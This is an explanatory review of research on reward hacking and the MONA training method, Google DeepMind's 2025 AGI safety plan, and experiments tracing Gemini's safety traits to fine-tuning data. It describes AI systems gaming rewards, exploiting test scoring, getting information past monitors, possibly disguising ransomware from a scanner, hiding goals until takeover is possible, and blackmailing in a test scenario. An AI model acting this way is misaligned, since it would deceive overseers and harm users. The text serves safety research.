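Approval can come from human ratings, a model trained to predict those ratings, another AI system or a hand-written rule. The agent can explain its action before the overseer judges it, although this gives it more opportunity to persuade the overseer misleadingly. The overseer can spend a lot of effort on a judgement, since judging happens during training and doesn't slow down the finished system. Safety depends most on how closely approval is tied to what the agent goes on to achieve. Farquhar and colleagues describe six options, ordered roughly from safest to least safe.

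| Basis for the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| How the overseer would finish the task after this action | Rules out plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| How useful the action looks if the agent carries on | The overseer has to see why the action helps |
| A forecast by a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee the reward from a hack without saying that it is a hack |
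| A simulation in which the overseer finishes the task | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| A simulation in which the agent finishes the task | Most of the incentives of ordinary RL return |
| What really happens when the agent finishes the task | This is ordinary RL |

The researchers expect the second option to be the right one in many cases, and used it in their main experiments.

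They demonstrated the danger of the later options with the loan task. They had a fixed copy of Gemini make a decision from each summary and used the result as the approval for that summary. The agent was still trained on only one step at a time, but its decisions came to depend on nationality again. It no longer had a reason to coordinate with its own later step, but it could earn approval by writing summaries that led the fixed copy to the biased answer. Developers might easily make this mistake, because checking what an action leads to seems like a more careful way to judge it.

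In the comments on Farquhar and colleagues' post, one reader worried that a computer-using agent trained this way would learn to take actions that looked good to its judges but achieved nothing. Shah answered with the example of booking a restaurant table. A careless overseer might approve of clicking on the menu link, but should then approve of going back, and is unlikely to make the same mistake again immediately. The agent would be a bit inefficient but still useful. Shah would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each click, which seemed safe to him and would prevent a lot of silly errors. Another commenter suggested that for long chains of reasoning, AI models could debate each step in front of a human. The human would mark down any step they couldn't follow, even a correct one.

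In practice, developers will often have to train a model to supply the approval. Heath tried this in the camera world, using simple classifiers that predicted whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to the hack. The approval was the difference between the two predictions. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

It is hard to learn much from this result. Heath trained the agents for between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and mostly used a single seed. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Longer training might have made the agent competent or brought the hacking back. Heath's classifiers also predict outcomes, so they are closer to the bottom of the table than human judgement would be.

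### How far ahead to optimise

MONA and ordinary RL are at opposite ends of a range. Between them, training can credit an action with the rewards from the next few steps and add the approval at the end of that window. A longer window, or *optimisation horizon*, generally makes the agent more capable but also gives it more opportunities to hack the reward.

In the camera world, the researchers varied the horizon from one step to the full 50 and added random noise to the approval to imitate a worse overseer. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. But even with a lot of noise, they found a horizon at which it performed strongly and didn't hack. Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, though it hacked less than with very noisy approval.

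The safe horizon also depended on how complicated the hack was. When the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera instead of one, the researchers could lengthen the horizon further before hacking appeared. In a real task, nobody knows in advance how many steps the shortest hack takes, so developers would have to assume a low number.

Step size matters in the same way. If one step is a day's work, an entire hack can take place within it, and MONA offers no protection. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough that people can evaluate each one accurately and no single step can do unacceptable harm. This could severely restrict a very capable system.

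A longer horizon doesn't always mean more reward. The researchers give a small decision problem in which an agent that optimises one step ahead scores 91 points, while one that optimises two steps ahead scores −91. The first agent does better only because the choice that looks best immediately also happens to be the best in the long run. The example rules out any simple proof that shorter horizons are safer. A short-sighted agent could also set up a hack by accident, because the set-up looks good in the short term. The researchers think this is unlikely and much less dangerous than a training process that searches for hacks.

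### Plans that the overseer can't foresee

MONA's main drawback is that the agent won't learn a good plan if the overseer can't see why it is good. AlphaGo's 37th move would have been very hard to learn with MONA, because experts watching the game thought it was a mistake. Richard Ngo makes the same objection to short-sighted training in general in *Arguments Against Myopic Training*. If an agent sends an email, ordinary RL can reward it based on the reply, but an overseer who has to judge the email immediately may have little idea whether it was worth sending.

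An agent trained this way can choose better actions than its overseer would have. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval reflects how well an expert would do after each action, MONA earns at least as much reward as the expert. Suppose a chess player in a hurry makes a move that gives a 50% chance of winning, but on reflection would rate another move at 60%. An agent trained with MONA learns the second move, whereas one that imitates the player learns the first. If the approval perfectly reflects the best possible play, MONA finds the best possible strategy. In 2026, Shah and Farquhar still argued that approval keeps MONA competitive because the agent can carry out long plans as long as the overseer can recognise and forecast the benefits.

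Ngo thinks such an overseer would bring back the original danger. To train an agent that can compete with ordinary RL, the overseer must approve of actions that lead to valuable situations. Gaining power often leads to such situations, so the overseer would end up approving of that too. Shah replied that an overseer who saw an agent trying to take over the world to collect more berries would disapprove, and that small errors in approval are much less likely to encourage a catastrophe than small errors in a reward for outcomes. The two came to see their main disagreement as whether people can judge an action other than by estimating its consequences. Shah accepted that an overseer would probably have to rely on consequences if the agent were more intelligent than the overseer. He hoped to keep the overseer ahead of the agent by providing enough help from other AI systems.

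This is a serious difficulty because Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for systems far more capable than humans, whose best plans an unaided person would be least able to assess. MONA is most attractive where people can accept a slightly worse plan but not an undetected hack.

In 2025, the group didn't recommend MONA for existing models because developers could still notice and patch most hacks, and the possible harm was limited. They made an exception for cases where even a few disguised failures would be intolerable and nobody fully trusts the monitor. Their example is an agent that learns to make money by sending out ransomware. A basic scanner would probably catch the malicious code at first, but if developers used the scanner's alarms as a penalty in ordinary RL, the agent might learn to disguise the code. They compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves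 the resistant bacteria alive. With MONA, the agent has no reason to learn the disguise unless the overseer thinks disguising code is a good idea.

Reward hacking on long programming tasks has since become a more pressing problem. *SpecBench* (2026) found that it grows with the size of the task. The benchmark's measure of hacking peaked at 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and at 100 on those with more than 25,000 lines. More capable models still hacked, but less.

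*SWE-Marathon* (2026), which gives agents software tasks lasting many hours, is closer to the problem that MONA addresses. On 15 of the 20 tasks that the researchers audited, at least one agent tried to exploit the scoring, and several attempts took more than 30 steps. The attempts used only 5% to 45% as many tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes) as honest work on the same task. None of them earned any reward, so ordinary RL wouldn't have reinforced them if the tasks had been part of training. These benchmarks show that current agents try long hacks, but not whether MONA would prevent them or how much it would reduce the useful work that agents do.

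### Hacks that fit inside one step

MONA does nothing to prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, the agent sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. MONA didn't discourage this, but the length penalty did, because such programs are long. Training a chatbot on ratings of its individual replies already resembles MONA, because each rating counts towards only one reply, and chatbots trained that way still flatter their users.

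Farquhar and colleagues reply that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect and less harmful, so replacing multi-step hacks with single-step ones is progress. This practical argument depends on keeping steps small. They expect developers to combine MONA with methods that help overseers make better judgements. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), a study of language models in small simulated worlds, similarly suggests that standard changes to how training assigns credit may not be enough to fix a flawed reward.

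Caleb Biddulph, who ran the camera experiments, has since worked on a different approach that can deal with hacks that occur within a single response. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) improves a model's written instructions instead of changing its parameters. One language model attempts the tasks, and a second reads the attempts and their rewards, then rewrites the instructions to increase the reward. If the reward encourages a hack, the hack should appear in the instructions in plain English.

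Biddulph and Carroll tested this on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an openly available model, with three flawed reward functions. One rewarded the model for agreeing with delusional ideas if the user seemed to trust AI, but for answering sensibly if the user was sceptical. When the new instructions led to frequent hacking, the instructions described the hack more consistently than the written reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning did. Biddulph and Carroll then had another language model delete the parts of the instructions about hacking. With the edited instructions, Qwen hacked less and did better by the standard they cared about, while keeping some of the legitimate improvement.

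This makes a hack visible and removable, whereas MONA is meant for hacks that nobody can see. In most of the experiments, the researchers also helped the second model by asking it to look for hacks, though a further test suggested that the advantage didn't depend on this. They also told the model that cleaned up the instructions which hack to remove.

### An agent with a goal of its own

MONA controls what training rewards, but a model can learn the wrong goal even from a good reward. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge that an agent trained with MONA might still care about the distant future. It could reason about its own goals while working on a task, then choose a single action that commits its later selves to a plan. Training wouldn't reward this, but an agent that does well in other ways might also be one that thinks like this. They call the concern reasonable but don't consider the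 outcome inevitable.

The same problem can come from training that precedes MONA. If that training gives a model a stable character, the character may lead it to pursue hacks that MONA itself never encourages. Ngo and Shah agree at least that training an agent short-sightedly doesn't guarantee that it will think short-sightedly. For example, A2, the imagined system that behaves well only to avoid being shut down, could earn full approval at every step.

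MONA might still make a model with a hidden goal easier to catch. In the loan task, ordinary RL taught the agent to get information past a monitor, but MONA didn't. A model with a hidden goal would be considerably more dangerous if it had already learned that skill in training.

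## What the 2025 safety plan asks of generalisation research

MONA removes one incentive to misbehave, but a model can still learn a goal that nobody intended. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind hopes to deal with both problems. Much of the 145-page plan has little to do with generalisation, but several of its main steps work only if a model's good behaviour in training carries over to situations that training never covered.

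### The plan in outline

The plan sorts severe risks into four kinds.

- *Misuse*: a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, such as a hacker attacking critical infrastructure.
- *Misalignment*: the AI knowingly does harm that its developers didn't want, for instance by giving a convincing answer that it knows is wrong.
- *Mistakes*: the AI doesn't know that it is doing harm. An agent running a power grid might burn out a line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance.
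- *Structural risks*: harm comes from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact, and no single one of them is at fault.

Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They expect ordinary safety engineering to prevent most severe mistakes, and think structural risks will often need new norms or institutions.

The 2025 safety plan uses "knowingly" very broadly. A model produces a harmful output knowingly if the reason for it lies in the model or its training, even if the model couldn't put that reason into words. If a model jokes about death to someone at a funeral without having been told about the funeral, the plan counts that as a mistake.

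The 2025 safety plan has two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train a model that has the right goals. The second, in case that fails, is to treat the model like an employee who may be working against the company. Developers restrict what it can access and use other systems to monitor what it does.

Two of the plan's assumptions matter most for generalisation research. The first is that developers will keep building AI with current methods, which use large amounts of computing power and data for learning and search. Samuel Albanie, a core contributor to the plan, discussed this assumption on AXRP (2025). If progress stalled, much of this research would matter less, but the danger would also be smaller. If a different method took over, the group says it would have to rethink the plan. The second assumption is that powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so the group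 prefers safety techniques that developers could quickly add to existing training.

The other assumption is *approximate continuity*, meaning that general capabilities don't make large jumps relative to computing power, data and research effort. They could still rise very fast in calendar time if AI automated the research. As evidence, the group cites one study that predicted scores on broad benchmarks to within 20 percentage points after a tenfold increase in computing power, and another that came within one point using a twentieth of the computing power. It found only a few tasks on which performance went from chance to above 90% in a single step. If capabilities grow this smoothly, the group can prepare for the next few generations of models and correct its approach as it goes.

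### Two sources of misalignment

The plan names two sources of misalignment, specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. They can combine if a model learns a fairly harmless habit from a flawed reward and then generalises it into a much worse one. In a 2024 experiment that the group cites, researchers trained models in settings that rewarded flattery and other minor gaming, and the models occasionally went on to tamper with the code that calculated their own reward.

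The story of the coding assistant whose goal is to get people to merge its pull requests has also changed. Its training feedback was correct in the 2022 version, but in the 2025 version it also earns rewards for changes with subtle faults, so faulty feedback and goal misgeneralisation both contribute to the failure. This is probably more realistic, and it fits Shah's doubts about sorting failures into inner and outer misalignment.

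The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Google's Safety Plan*, calls the two-source account an accounting identity, because any unwanted goal must mean that the developers specified the wrong thing or didn't specify enough. He worries that this makes alignment look like the default and misalignment look like it happens only when one of two things goes wrong. A model might, for example, pick up an extra goal because it helps for a while, then never lose it. Brown and Young's maze agents did something like this when they kept valuing features of their first target after training had moved to another.

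The distinction between specification gaming and goal misgeneralization is useful in the plan because it addresses the first with better oversight and the second with a wider range of training situations. Mowshowitz is right that the two labels explain little by themselves.

### The least certain step towards deception

The risk that most concerns the group is *deceptive alignment*. A deceptively aligned model has a long-term goal that it knows its developers don't want, and deliberately takes power away from people to achieve it. The group thinks this would take three things:

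- *Planning.* The model can work out how to achieve a goal in unfamiliar circumstances. The group considers this very likely as capabilities improve.
- *Specification gaming.* Training rewards some sort of misaligned behaviour. This is already very common and hard to avoid.
- *Goal misgeneralization.* The model learns an unwanted goal that extends over a long period. The group's estimates range from "very unlikely" to "plausible", because nobody had yet observed this happening.

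The estimate for the worst kind of misalignment therefore depends mostly on whether a model trained on fairly short tasks would learn a goal that extends years into the future.

One argument that training might produce long-term goals is that it favours broad, high-level concepts, and a goal built from such concepts, like "get my changes merged", has no natural time limit. Shah gave the opposing argument to 80,000 Hours. Developers might run reinforcement learning on tasks that last a week or a month, but not a year. He would therefore expect a misaligned model to look for ways to get a high score by the end of the task, which would give it little reason to take over the world. He thinks longer-term goals are possible but shouldn't be the default prediction.

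The experiments so far barely address this question. Agents trained on 25-step episodes in Monster Gridworld kept collecting shields in 200-step episodes, but picking up the next shield takes no long-term planning.

The plan sets aside a related problem called *goal drift*, in which a model forms new concepts while in use and its goals change as a result. The group argued in April 2025 that models were still much too weak at this kind of learning for drift to be a near-term concern, and said developers should keep checking. Mowshowitz suspected that this assessment was already wrong.

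### Why good feedback on some inputs isn't enough

The plan's main answer to specification gaming is *amplified oversight*, which uses AI to help people judge AI. Suppose a model writes a contract thousands of pages long. Lawyers would need a very long time to check it, but a second model could look for flaws and show the lawyers the few lines that matter. The aim is for people to judge as well as they would if they understood all of the model's reasons and had unlimited time to think.

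Even a perfect judge would judge only what the model does during training, and a correct reward didn't stop the CoinRun agent from learning to run to the right. In 2022, Shah and colleagues pointed out that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training. There is no major world war, for instance, and quantum computers haven't replaced ordinary ones. A change in one of these features could make a few AI systems fail, which could change the world further and cause other systems to fail.

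Amplified oversight will also be expensive, so developers can't use it on everything. They have to decide which inputs are worth the cost.

The *robust training* part of the plan deals with this choice. Its central question is which tasks a model must see in training to act well in every new situation. Shah and colleagues name three main techniques in the plan, and small experiments have already shown how each could fall short.

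*Active learning* selects the examples the model would learn most from, often those it is least certain about. This requires the model to be uncertain where it is likely to be wrong, but some of Trinh and colleagues' CoinRun agents asked for help too late.

*Automated adversarial training* searches for inputs that make the model behave badly, then trains the model on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' chest maze showed that this can backfire if the adversary misjudges how well the model could have done.

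*Online training* continues after release, so the model gets feedback on whatever situations come up. In Tree Gridworld, this feedback was correct but arrived after the agent had cut down the forest.

These experiments show that adding more data isn't enough unless it includes the right cases early enough in training. They used small agents on simple tasks, so they don't establish that robust training will fail for a large language model.

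Google DeepMind's public announcement, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), made a more confident claim than the plan. It said that robust training, uncertainty estimation and other work could cover a range of real-world situations, "creating AI that can be trusted". The plan says it is unclear how anyone could demonstrate enough coverage.

### The three remedies from 2022

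The 2022 paper on goal misgeneralization proposed three general remedies. The 2025 plan includes all three, but with very different emphasis on each.

| Remedy | Main difficulty | Place in the 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|
| More varied training data | Nobody can foresee all the variety that will matter | Robust training, part of the first line of defence |
| Keeping track of uncertainty | The model may be too cautious, or rely too much on prior assumptions | Helps to choose training examples and tells monitors when to ask for a closer look |
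| Understanding inductive bias | Theory can't yet say which goal a model will learn | Mostly left to longer-term research |

Varied training data has the most experimental support. It fixed goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun and Monster Gridworld, where the researchers knew exactly which feature to vary. Developers of a general assistant don't know this. In 2022, Shah and colleagues noted that researchers often fail to include the right variety even for image classification, a much simpler task.

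The flight-booking assistant shows how keeping track of uncertainty could help. Suppose it kept both sets of weights that fit Alice's past choices. Both sets lead to the same choices on trips 1 and 2, so it could book those flights without asking. On trip 3, the cheap daytime flight scores higher under one set and the expensive night flight scores higher under the other, so the assistant would ask Alice.

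But many other weights also fit her choices, including some that favour higher prices. If the assistant acted only when all of them led to the same choice, it would have to ask Alice whether she wanted the cheaper of two otherwise identical flights, and it would ask too often to be much use.

It could average the scores instead. Say it gives Alice's real weights a probability p and the wrong weights a probability 1 − p. On trip 3, the cheap flight scores 8 points more than the night flight by the real weights and 7 points less by the wrong ones. Its average lead is

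8p − 7(1 − p) = 15p − 7,

so the assistant books it if p is above 7/15, or about 0.47. Both sets of weights fit Alice's past choices perfectly, so those choices give no reason to change p. The booking depends on the probability that the designers started with.

Another difficulty is that nobody can list all the goals that fit a large neural network's training data. Researchers can train several networks and compare them, but the networks may share an inductive bias and all learn the same wrong goal. For example, if ten CoinRun agents all learned to run to the right instead of to get the coin, comparing them would not reveal the mistake.

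This makes the third remedy important. Someone who understood inductive bias well enough could predict which goal training would produce, and perhaps change the training to favour the intended one.

### What a better understanding would deliver

Generalisation research could help models learn from flawed feedback. In *weak-to-strong generalisation*, a weaker overseer trains a stronger model, and researchers try to get the model to learn what the overseer meant without copying the overseer's errors. If this worked, people could train a model on questions they can't reliably answer themselves. Shah and colleagues say in the plan that there is no good theory of how to design inductive biases that would guarantee this kind of generalisation.

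The plan gives an example of how such a method can go wrong. Researchers tried to find out what a language model believes by looking for a signal in its internal activity that behaves consistently. If the signal gives a statement a probability of, say, 0.8, it should give the opposite statement 0.2. They hoped such a signal would track the truth. But Farquhar and others showed in 2023 that arbitrary features can meet this requirement equally well. In practice, the method picked up whatever feature stood out most in the dataset, and the researchers had no way to make it choose the one they wanted.

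A better understanding could also support a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. The plan describes four kinds, in which developers could argue that a model isn't capable of severe harm, that they would catch it in time, that its training gave it the right goal, or that they have examined its workings and found them safe. Goal misgeneralization is a major obstacle to the argument from training, because correct rewards don't guarantee the right goal.

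For now, Google DeepMind doesn't expect to rely on that argument. Shah told Wiblin that in the medium term the company will probably argue that Gemini is safe by showing that it can monitor and contain the model, at least for misalignment and use inside the company. This makes Gemini's near-term safety depend less on anyone predicting its goals.

The plan also treats some pretraining data as a risk. A model that reads many predictions that AI will turn against people might learn to behave that way. The group cites an experiment in which training on documents about reward hacking made a model hack rewards. Shah said on the podcast that, two or three years earlier, many people had wanted to add alignment research to pretraining data so that models would be better at such research. He said opinion had largely reversed by the time of the interview, partly because these documents might teach a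 model how a malicious AI behaves.

Despite these possible uses, the plan leaves the general science of deep learning, which includes research on grokking and circuit efficiency, outside its main approach. It lists the field with mathematical work on agents and formal methods, as research that may take longer but could make AI safer. This is because the plan prefers techniques that developers could use at short notice, and developers can't yet use the grokking results to predict which goal Gemini will learn. Mowshowitz accepts that Google needn't do everything, but thinks it would be a great place for long-term work and doubts that universities will do this work if Google doesn't.

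The plan has solid evidence that training can produce wrong goals, and that the right variety of data can prevent this in small environments. Researchers still only hope that they will be able to choose that variety for a general assistant and predict the assistant's goal from its training.

### From models that can't take over to models that can

Shah told the podcast that AI will at some point go from being unable to take over to being able to, and that safety techniques have to work both before and after that change. A misaligned model that knew when it could take over could behave well until then. Developers could therefore test their methods thoroughly on weaker models and still not know whether those methods would work on models capable of taking over.

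Mowshowitz thinks the plan is weakest here. In his view, developers would use amplified oversight to detect misalignment, then train the model until they could detect no more. They would have to hope that it had learned to be aligned everywhere, not just to look aligned where they checked. He agrees that training on a wider range of situations would help a little, but he thinks behaviour outside that range will matter most when the stakes are highest, and he considers that problem mostly unsolvable.

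He also challenges the continuity assumption. Even if capabilities grow smoothly, a model's behaviour may change suddenly when a new strategy becomes good enough to use. For example, an agent might never try to deceive its overseers when it could succeed 40% of the time, but might try immediately once it could succeed 99% of the time.

Shah accepts part of this. He told Wiblin that a large jump in capability from one version to the next was pretty unlikely, but that a model's tendency to behave badly could change significantly, because small changes late in training can have big effects. If a safety case relies on the model being well behaved, he would therefore test each new version before release. Google's tests of this kind mostly cover present-day harms, such as helping someone to write a suicide note, and wouldn't reveal a model that was waiting for an opportunity to take over.

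Mowshowitz suggests that developers could test the plan's oversight in advance by asking people who can't program to judge code with the help of AI, which would imitate the gap between humans and a far more capable system. The plan cites a similar 2024 study, in which models debated about code in front of judges with no coding experience. The findings were mostly negative. In another experiment, training models to debate improved a judge's accuracy by only about 4%. These are early results with older models, but they give little reason to be confident that the method will work across a much larger gap.

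Shah is hopeful because researchers can start on the underlying difficulties now, including oversight and interpretability, and improve their methods as models get better. He doesn't base this hope on the good behaviour of today's models, because his original worry was that people might be unable to follow the reasoning of superhuman systems, and current models don't yet pose that problem. According to the transcript in *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, his team usually looks between three months and five years ahead and doesn't start by trying to align superintelligence.

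He has also replied to critics that the methods only have to generalise from the last model that can't take over to the first that can, which is a much smaller gap than the one between today's models and superintelligence. This is a good answer if neighbouring models tend to learn similar goals, but a weaker one if small changes in training can alter a model's behaviour as much as Shah told Wiblin they can.

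For systems well beyond that point, the plan relies partly on *bootstrapping*, in which aligned models help to align their successors. Only the first line of defence makes this possible, because monitoring might stop a misaligned model from causing a disaster but can't make it do its best at research that people would struggle to check. Mowshowitz considers bootstrapping the real core of the plan and thinks alignment research is one of the worst tasks to give a model that nobody fully trusts. The group describes automated research as a way to speed up its work, not as the main goal.

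Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent AI debate as an oversight method, took a position between these two in a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed. He thought the leading companies' broadly similar plans could work, but that nobody had a strong argument that they would. He expected a crucial "phase shift" as models moved beyond human intelligence.

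## Where Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour comes from in training

The 2025 plan favours safety techniques that developers can quickly add to existing training. To use them on Gemini, developers first have to decide which stage of training to change. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability group reported that, contrary to its expectations, most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour seemed to come from pretraining and SFT together.

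### Gemini with and without the later stages

For *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Josh Engels, Arthur Conmy, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda began with versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had been through pretraining only. They fine-tuned both on Gemini's own mixture of SFT data and went no further. They then compared these models with the production versions on several kinds of test:

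- *Alignment dilemmas.* The group adapted Petri, an automated auditing tool, so that each dilemma fitted into a single prompt. An autorater (a language model that grades responses) judged how often Gemini made the wrong decision and how often it realised that it was in an evaluation.
- *Breaking constraints.* A published benchmark called ODCV tests whether an agent will break rules to reach a target.
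- *Refusals.* These tests measured how often Gemini refused harmless requests that look harmful, and how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful ones.
- *Reward hacking.* Gemini worked as a coding agent and had to speed up an algorithm. A script that it couldn't edit timed the result, and an autorater looked for cheating of any kind.
- *Real prompts.* Autoraters looked for various behaviours in the models' reasoning and responses on 50,000 random, anonymised user prompts from AI Studio, Google's site for trying out its models.

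The SFT-only models and the production models scored about the same across the tests. The group concluded that SFT is a good place to intervene in Gemini's behaviour. It did not extend the claim to other companies' models, and warned that future versions of Gemini might differ.

The researchers also think that many of the autoraters' flags on real prompts were false positives, which could hide a difference between models. Suppose an autorater wrongly flags 2% of acceptable responses, and one model behaves badly in 0.1% of responses and another in 0.3%. The measured rates would be about 2.1% and 2.3%, which look almost the same even though the second model misbehaves three times as often.

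One commenter suggested more bluntly that Google might just be bad at reinforcement learning for safety. If that training has little effect, the production model will resemble the SFT-only one, and comparing them can't show what better reinforcement learning could do. This is a good objection to any general claim that SFT determines a model's safety. It matters less for the group's narrower conclusion, because most of the present Gemini's behaviour would still come from SFT.

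The same commenter suggested that the audits might miss the properties that reinforcement learning does change. This is plausible, because Højmark and colleagues could detect o3's growing sensitivity to its grader only by changing the model's beliefs about the grader. None of the Gemini tests did anything similar.

Readers also asked how much of the behaviour came from pretraining alone, and whether "SFT" included training on the outputs of a model that had been given special instructions. The second question matters because SFT can pass on the effects of other training. If the teacher model that wrote the example responses had been trained with reinforcement learning, the student model could pick up some of what the teacher learned from it.

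### Seven reasons why deleting examples might fail

In *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, Engels and Nanda of Google DeepMind report that deleting the SFT example responses that show a bad trait, then retraining, is often surprisingly ineffective at removing the trait from the model. When they filtered displays of negative emotion out of Gemini's SFT data, for instance, the model still seemed to learn the trait from related behaviour in the remaining data.

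They considered seven possible explanations:

- *Mild traces.* Some responses show the trait so faintly that the filter misses them, and the model generalises from these to stronger forms.
- *Subliminal learning.* A teacher's traits pass to the student through data that has nothing to do with them.
- *A persona from pretraining.* The model has read about Gemini during pretraining. SFT teaches it that it is Gemini, so it takes on the rest of that character.
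- *A persona inferred from SFT.* The model works out what sort of assistant would have written all these responses, and that assistant has the trait.
- *Gaps in the prompts.* The SFT prompts don't settle how to behave in the test situation, so the model falls back on habits from pretraining.
- *Bad prompts.* Some prompts teach odd behaviour however good the responses are. A model trained only on answers to trick questions might become strange even if every answer were perfect.
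- *Fixed by pretraining.* The trait would appear after any SFT.

The two persona explanations draw on the *persona selection model*. On this view, a language model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, and later training selects the character that best fits the new data. A filter may therefore remove every example of a trait without making that character less likely.

### Swapping one ingredient at a time

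To choose between these explanations, Engels and Nanda developed *post-training diffing*, which compares a training pipeline that produces the trait with one that doesn't. The two pipelines differ in their pretrained model, SFT prompts and SFT responses. Engels and Nanda used Gemini 3 Flash and Olmo 3, an open model whose training data anyone can download.

They looked at three traits that Gemini had after SFT:

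- *Date confusion.* Gemini doubts that the year is really 2026. The test asks it to summarise documents from that year, using 800 prompts, and counts the responses that express doubt in either the reasoning or the answer.
- *Blackmail.* In a contrived scenario, adapted from a well-known test called agentic misalignment, an AI agent at a company finds compromising information about an executive in the company's email. The score is how often the agent uses it as blackmail.
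- *Negative emotion.* The researchers repeatedly tell Gemini that it is wrong, and an autorater scores the intensity of its distress from 0 to 10.

The method then goes through the following steps.

1. Train the pretrained Gemini on Olmo's prompts and Olmo's responses. If the trait survives, pretraining has probably fixed it, or both sets of prompts leave the behaviour open.
2. Train the pretrained Gemini on the same prompts, but with responses from a finished Gemini model. If the trait survives this time, Olmo's prompts are enough to produce it, so nothing peculiar to Gemini's prompts is needed.
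3. If the trait appears with Gemini's responses but not with Olmo's, the responses must be responsible. Mix the two sets in different ways to find out which responses matter.

Researchers who want to trace a behaviour to its training data more often estimate what would happen if they removed a few examples. That works when a few examples cause the behaviour. But suppose that 5,000 responses each hint at a trait and any 1,000 of them are enough to teach it. Removing any 500 will have no effect, so no small group will appear to cause the trait. Swapping responses avoids some of this difficulty because the new ones can train the model away from the trait. It also keeps the prompts the same, so researchers can replace any number of responses without shrinking the dataset.

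### What happened when the teacher changed

Engels and Nanda took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data and prepared four sets of responses to them. One was Olmo's original training data, written by the open models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The others came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. Engels and Nanda then fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set separately.

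Date confusion and blackmail both persisted in students trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses, but not in those trained on Olmo's. Experiments with Kimi and GLM also supported the view that the teacher matters, so the result wasn't specific to Olmo's responses. Students of higher-scoring teachers tended to score higher themselves.

The teachers scored consistently higher than their students for date confusion, but the students scored higher for blackmail. The researchers suggest that a given set of prompts may pass on only some of a teacher's traits.

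Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when Gemini's SFT prompts were replaced with Olmo's, and didn't depend significantly on which teacher wrote the responses. This suggests that something specific to Gemini's prompts produces it, either because they leave the behaviour open or because some of them draw frustrated responses from the teacher. Pretraining seems to contribute too, since the pretrained Gemini scored noticeably higher than the pretrained Olmo after both trained on Olmo's data.

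### Replacing the answers or dropping the prompts

The researchers next tried mixtures of Gemini's and Olmo's responses. When they randomly chose one of the two responses for each prompt, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share. The blackmail results were noisier, and blackmail seemed to require fewer Gemini responses to appear.

They then used autoraters to find which of the 10,000 prompts had a response from Gemini or Olmo that mentioned a date (734 prompts) or involved role-play (540). They tested the date prompts' effect on date confusion and the role-play prompts' effect on blackmail.

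| Responses to the chosen prompts | Responses to all other prompts | Trait after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
| None (prompts dropped) | Gemini's | Present, almost unchanged |
| None (prompts dropped) | Olmo's | Absent, almost unchanged |

Changing the teacher for 5–7% of the prompts removed the trait, but deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. This is the study's most important result, because a filter works by deleting prompts.

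A toy calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose each Gemini response to a date prompt adds 1 point towards doubting the date, each of its other responses adds 0.05, and Olmo's responses subtract the same amounts. The trained model doubts the date if the total is above zero. With only Gemini's responses, the date prompts contribute 734 points and the other 9,266 prompts contribute about 463. Dropping the date prompts leaves 463, so the model still doubts the date. Using Olmo's responses for the date prompts makes the total −734 + 463 = −271, so the model no longer doubts the date. Using Gemini's responses for the date prompts and Olmo's for the rest makes the total 734 − 463 = 271, so the model doubts the date.

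The numbers are invented, and the real change is more gradual than a cut-off at zero. But the calculation fits the researchers' interpretation of date confusion. They think the confusion comes mostly from the date prompts but is also consistent with the rest of Gemini's responses, so it persists when the date prompts are removed.

They attribute the blackmail to Gemini's tendency to role-play, which a student model picks up from training on Gemini's responses. If so, a student that has learned to stay in a role will also play a scheming employee in a contrived office scenario. The blackmail score would then be a poor measure of whether Gemini would blackmail anyone outside a story, although a model that can't reliably tell the difference would still be dangerous.

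The evidence for role-play as the particular cause is weaker than the table suggests. Almost every mixture the researchers tried affected blackmail, whereas only the date prompts affected date confusion more than their share of the data would predict. One mixture used Gemini's responses for only 89 prompts from a safety dataset, chosen because Gemini or Olmo had refused to answer them. Blackmail increased even though these prompts made up less than 1% of the mixture. The researchers call all these results preliminary.

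### What the swaps rule out

For date confusion and blackmail, the swaps are strong evidence against the idea that pretraining determines the trait, because the same pretrained model lost it when given different responses. They are also evidence against explanations based on the prompts, because Olmo's prompts were enough to produce both traits when Gemini wrote the responses.

Subliminal learning also looks unlikely, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different initial parameters. Researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme found that a student model came to prefer owls after training on number sequences from a teacher that preferred owls, but only when both had the same base model.

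A signal can also be hidden without being subliminal in that strict sense. According to *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), students from different model families have picked up a teacher's attitudes from ordinary instruction data in other experiments, even after the whole dataset had been paraphrased. Researchers call this *phantom transfer* and haven't settled how it works. It could be an extreme case of mild traces that neither people nor autoraters recognise.

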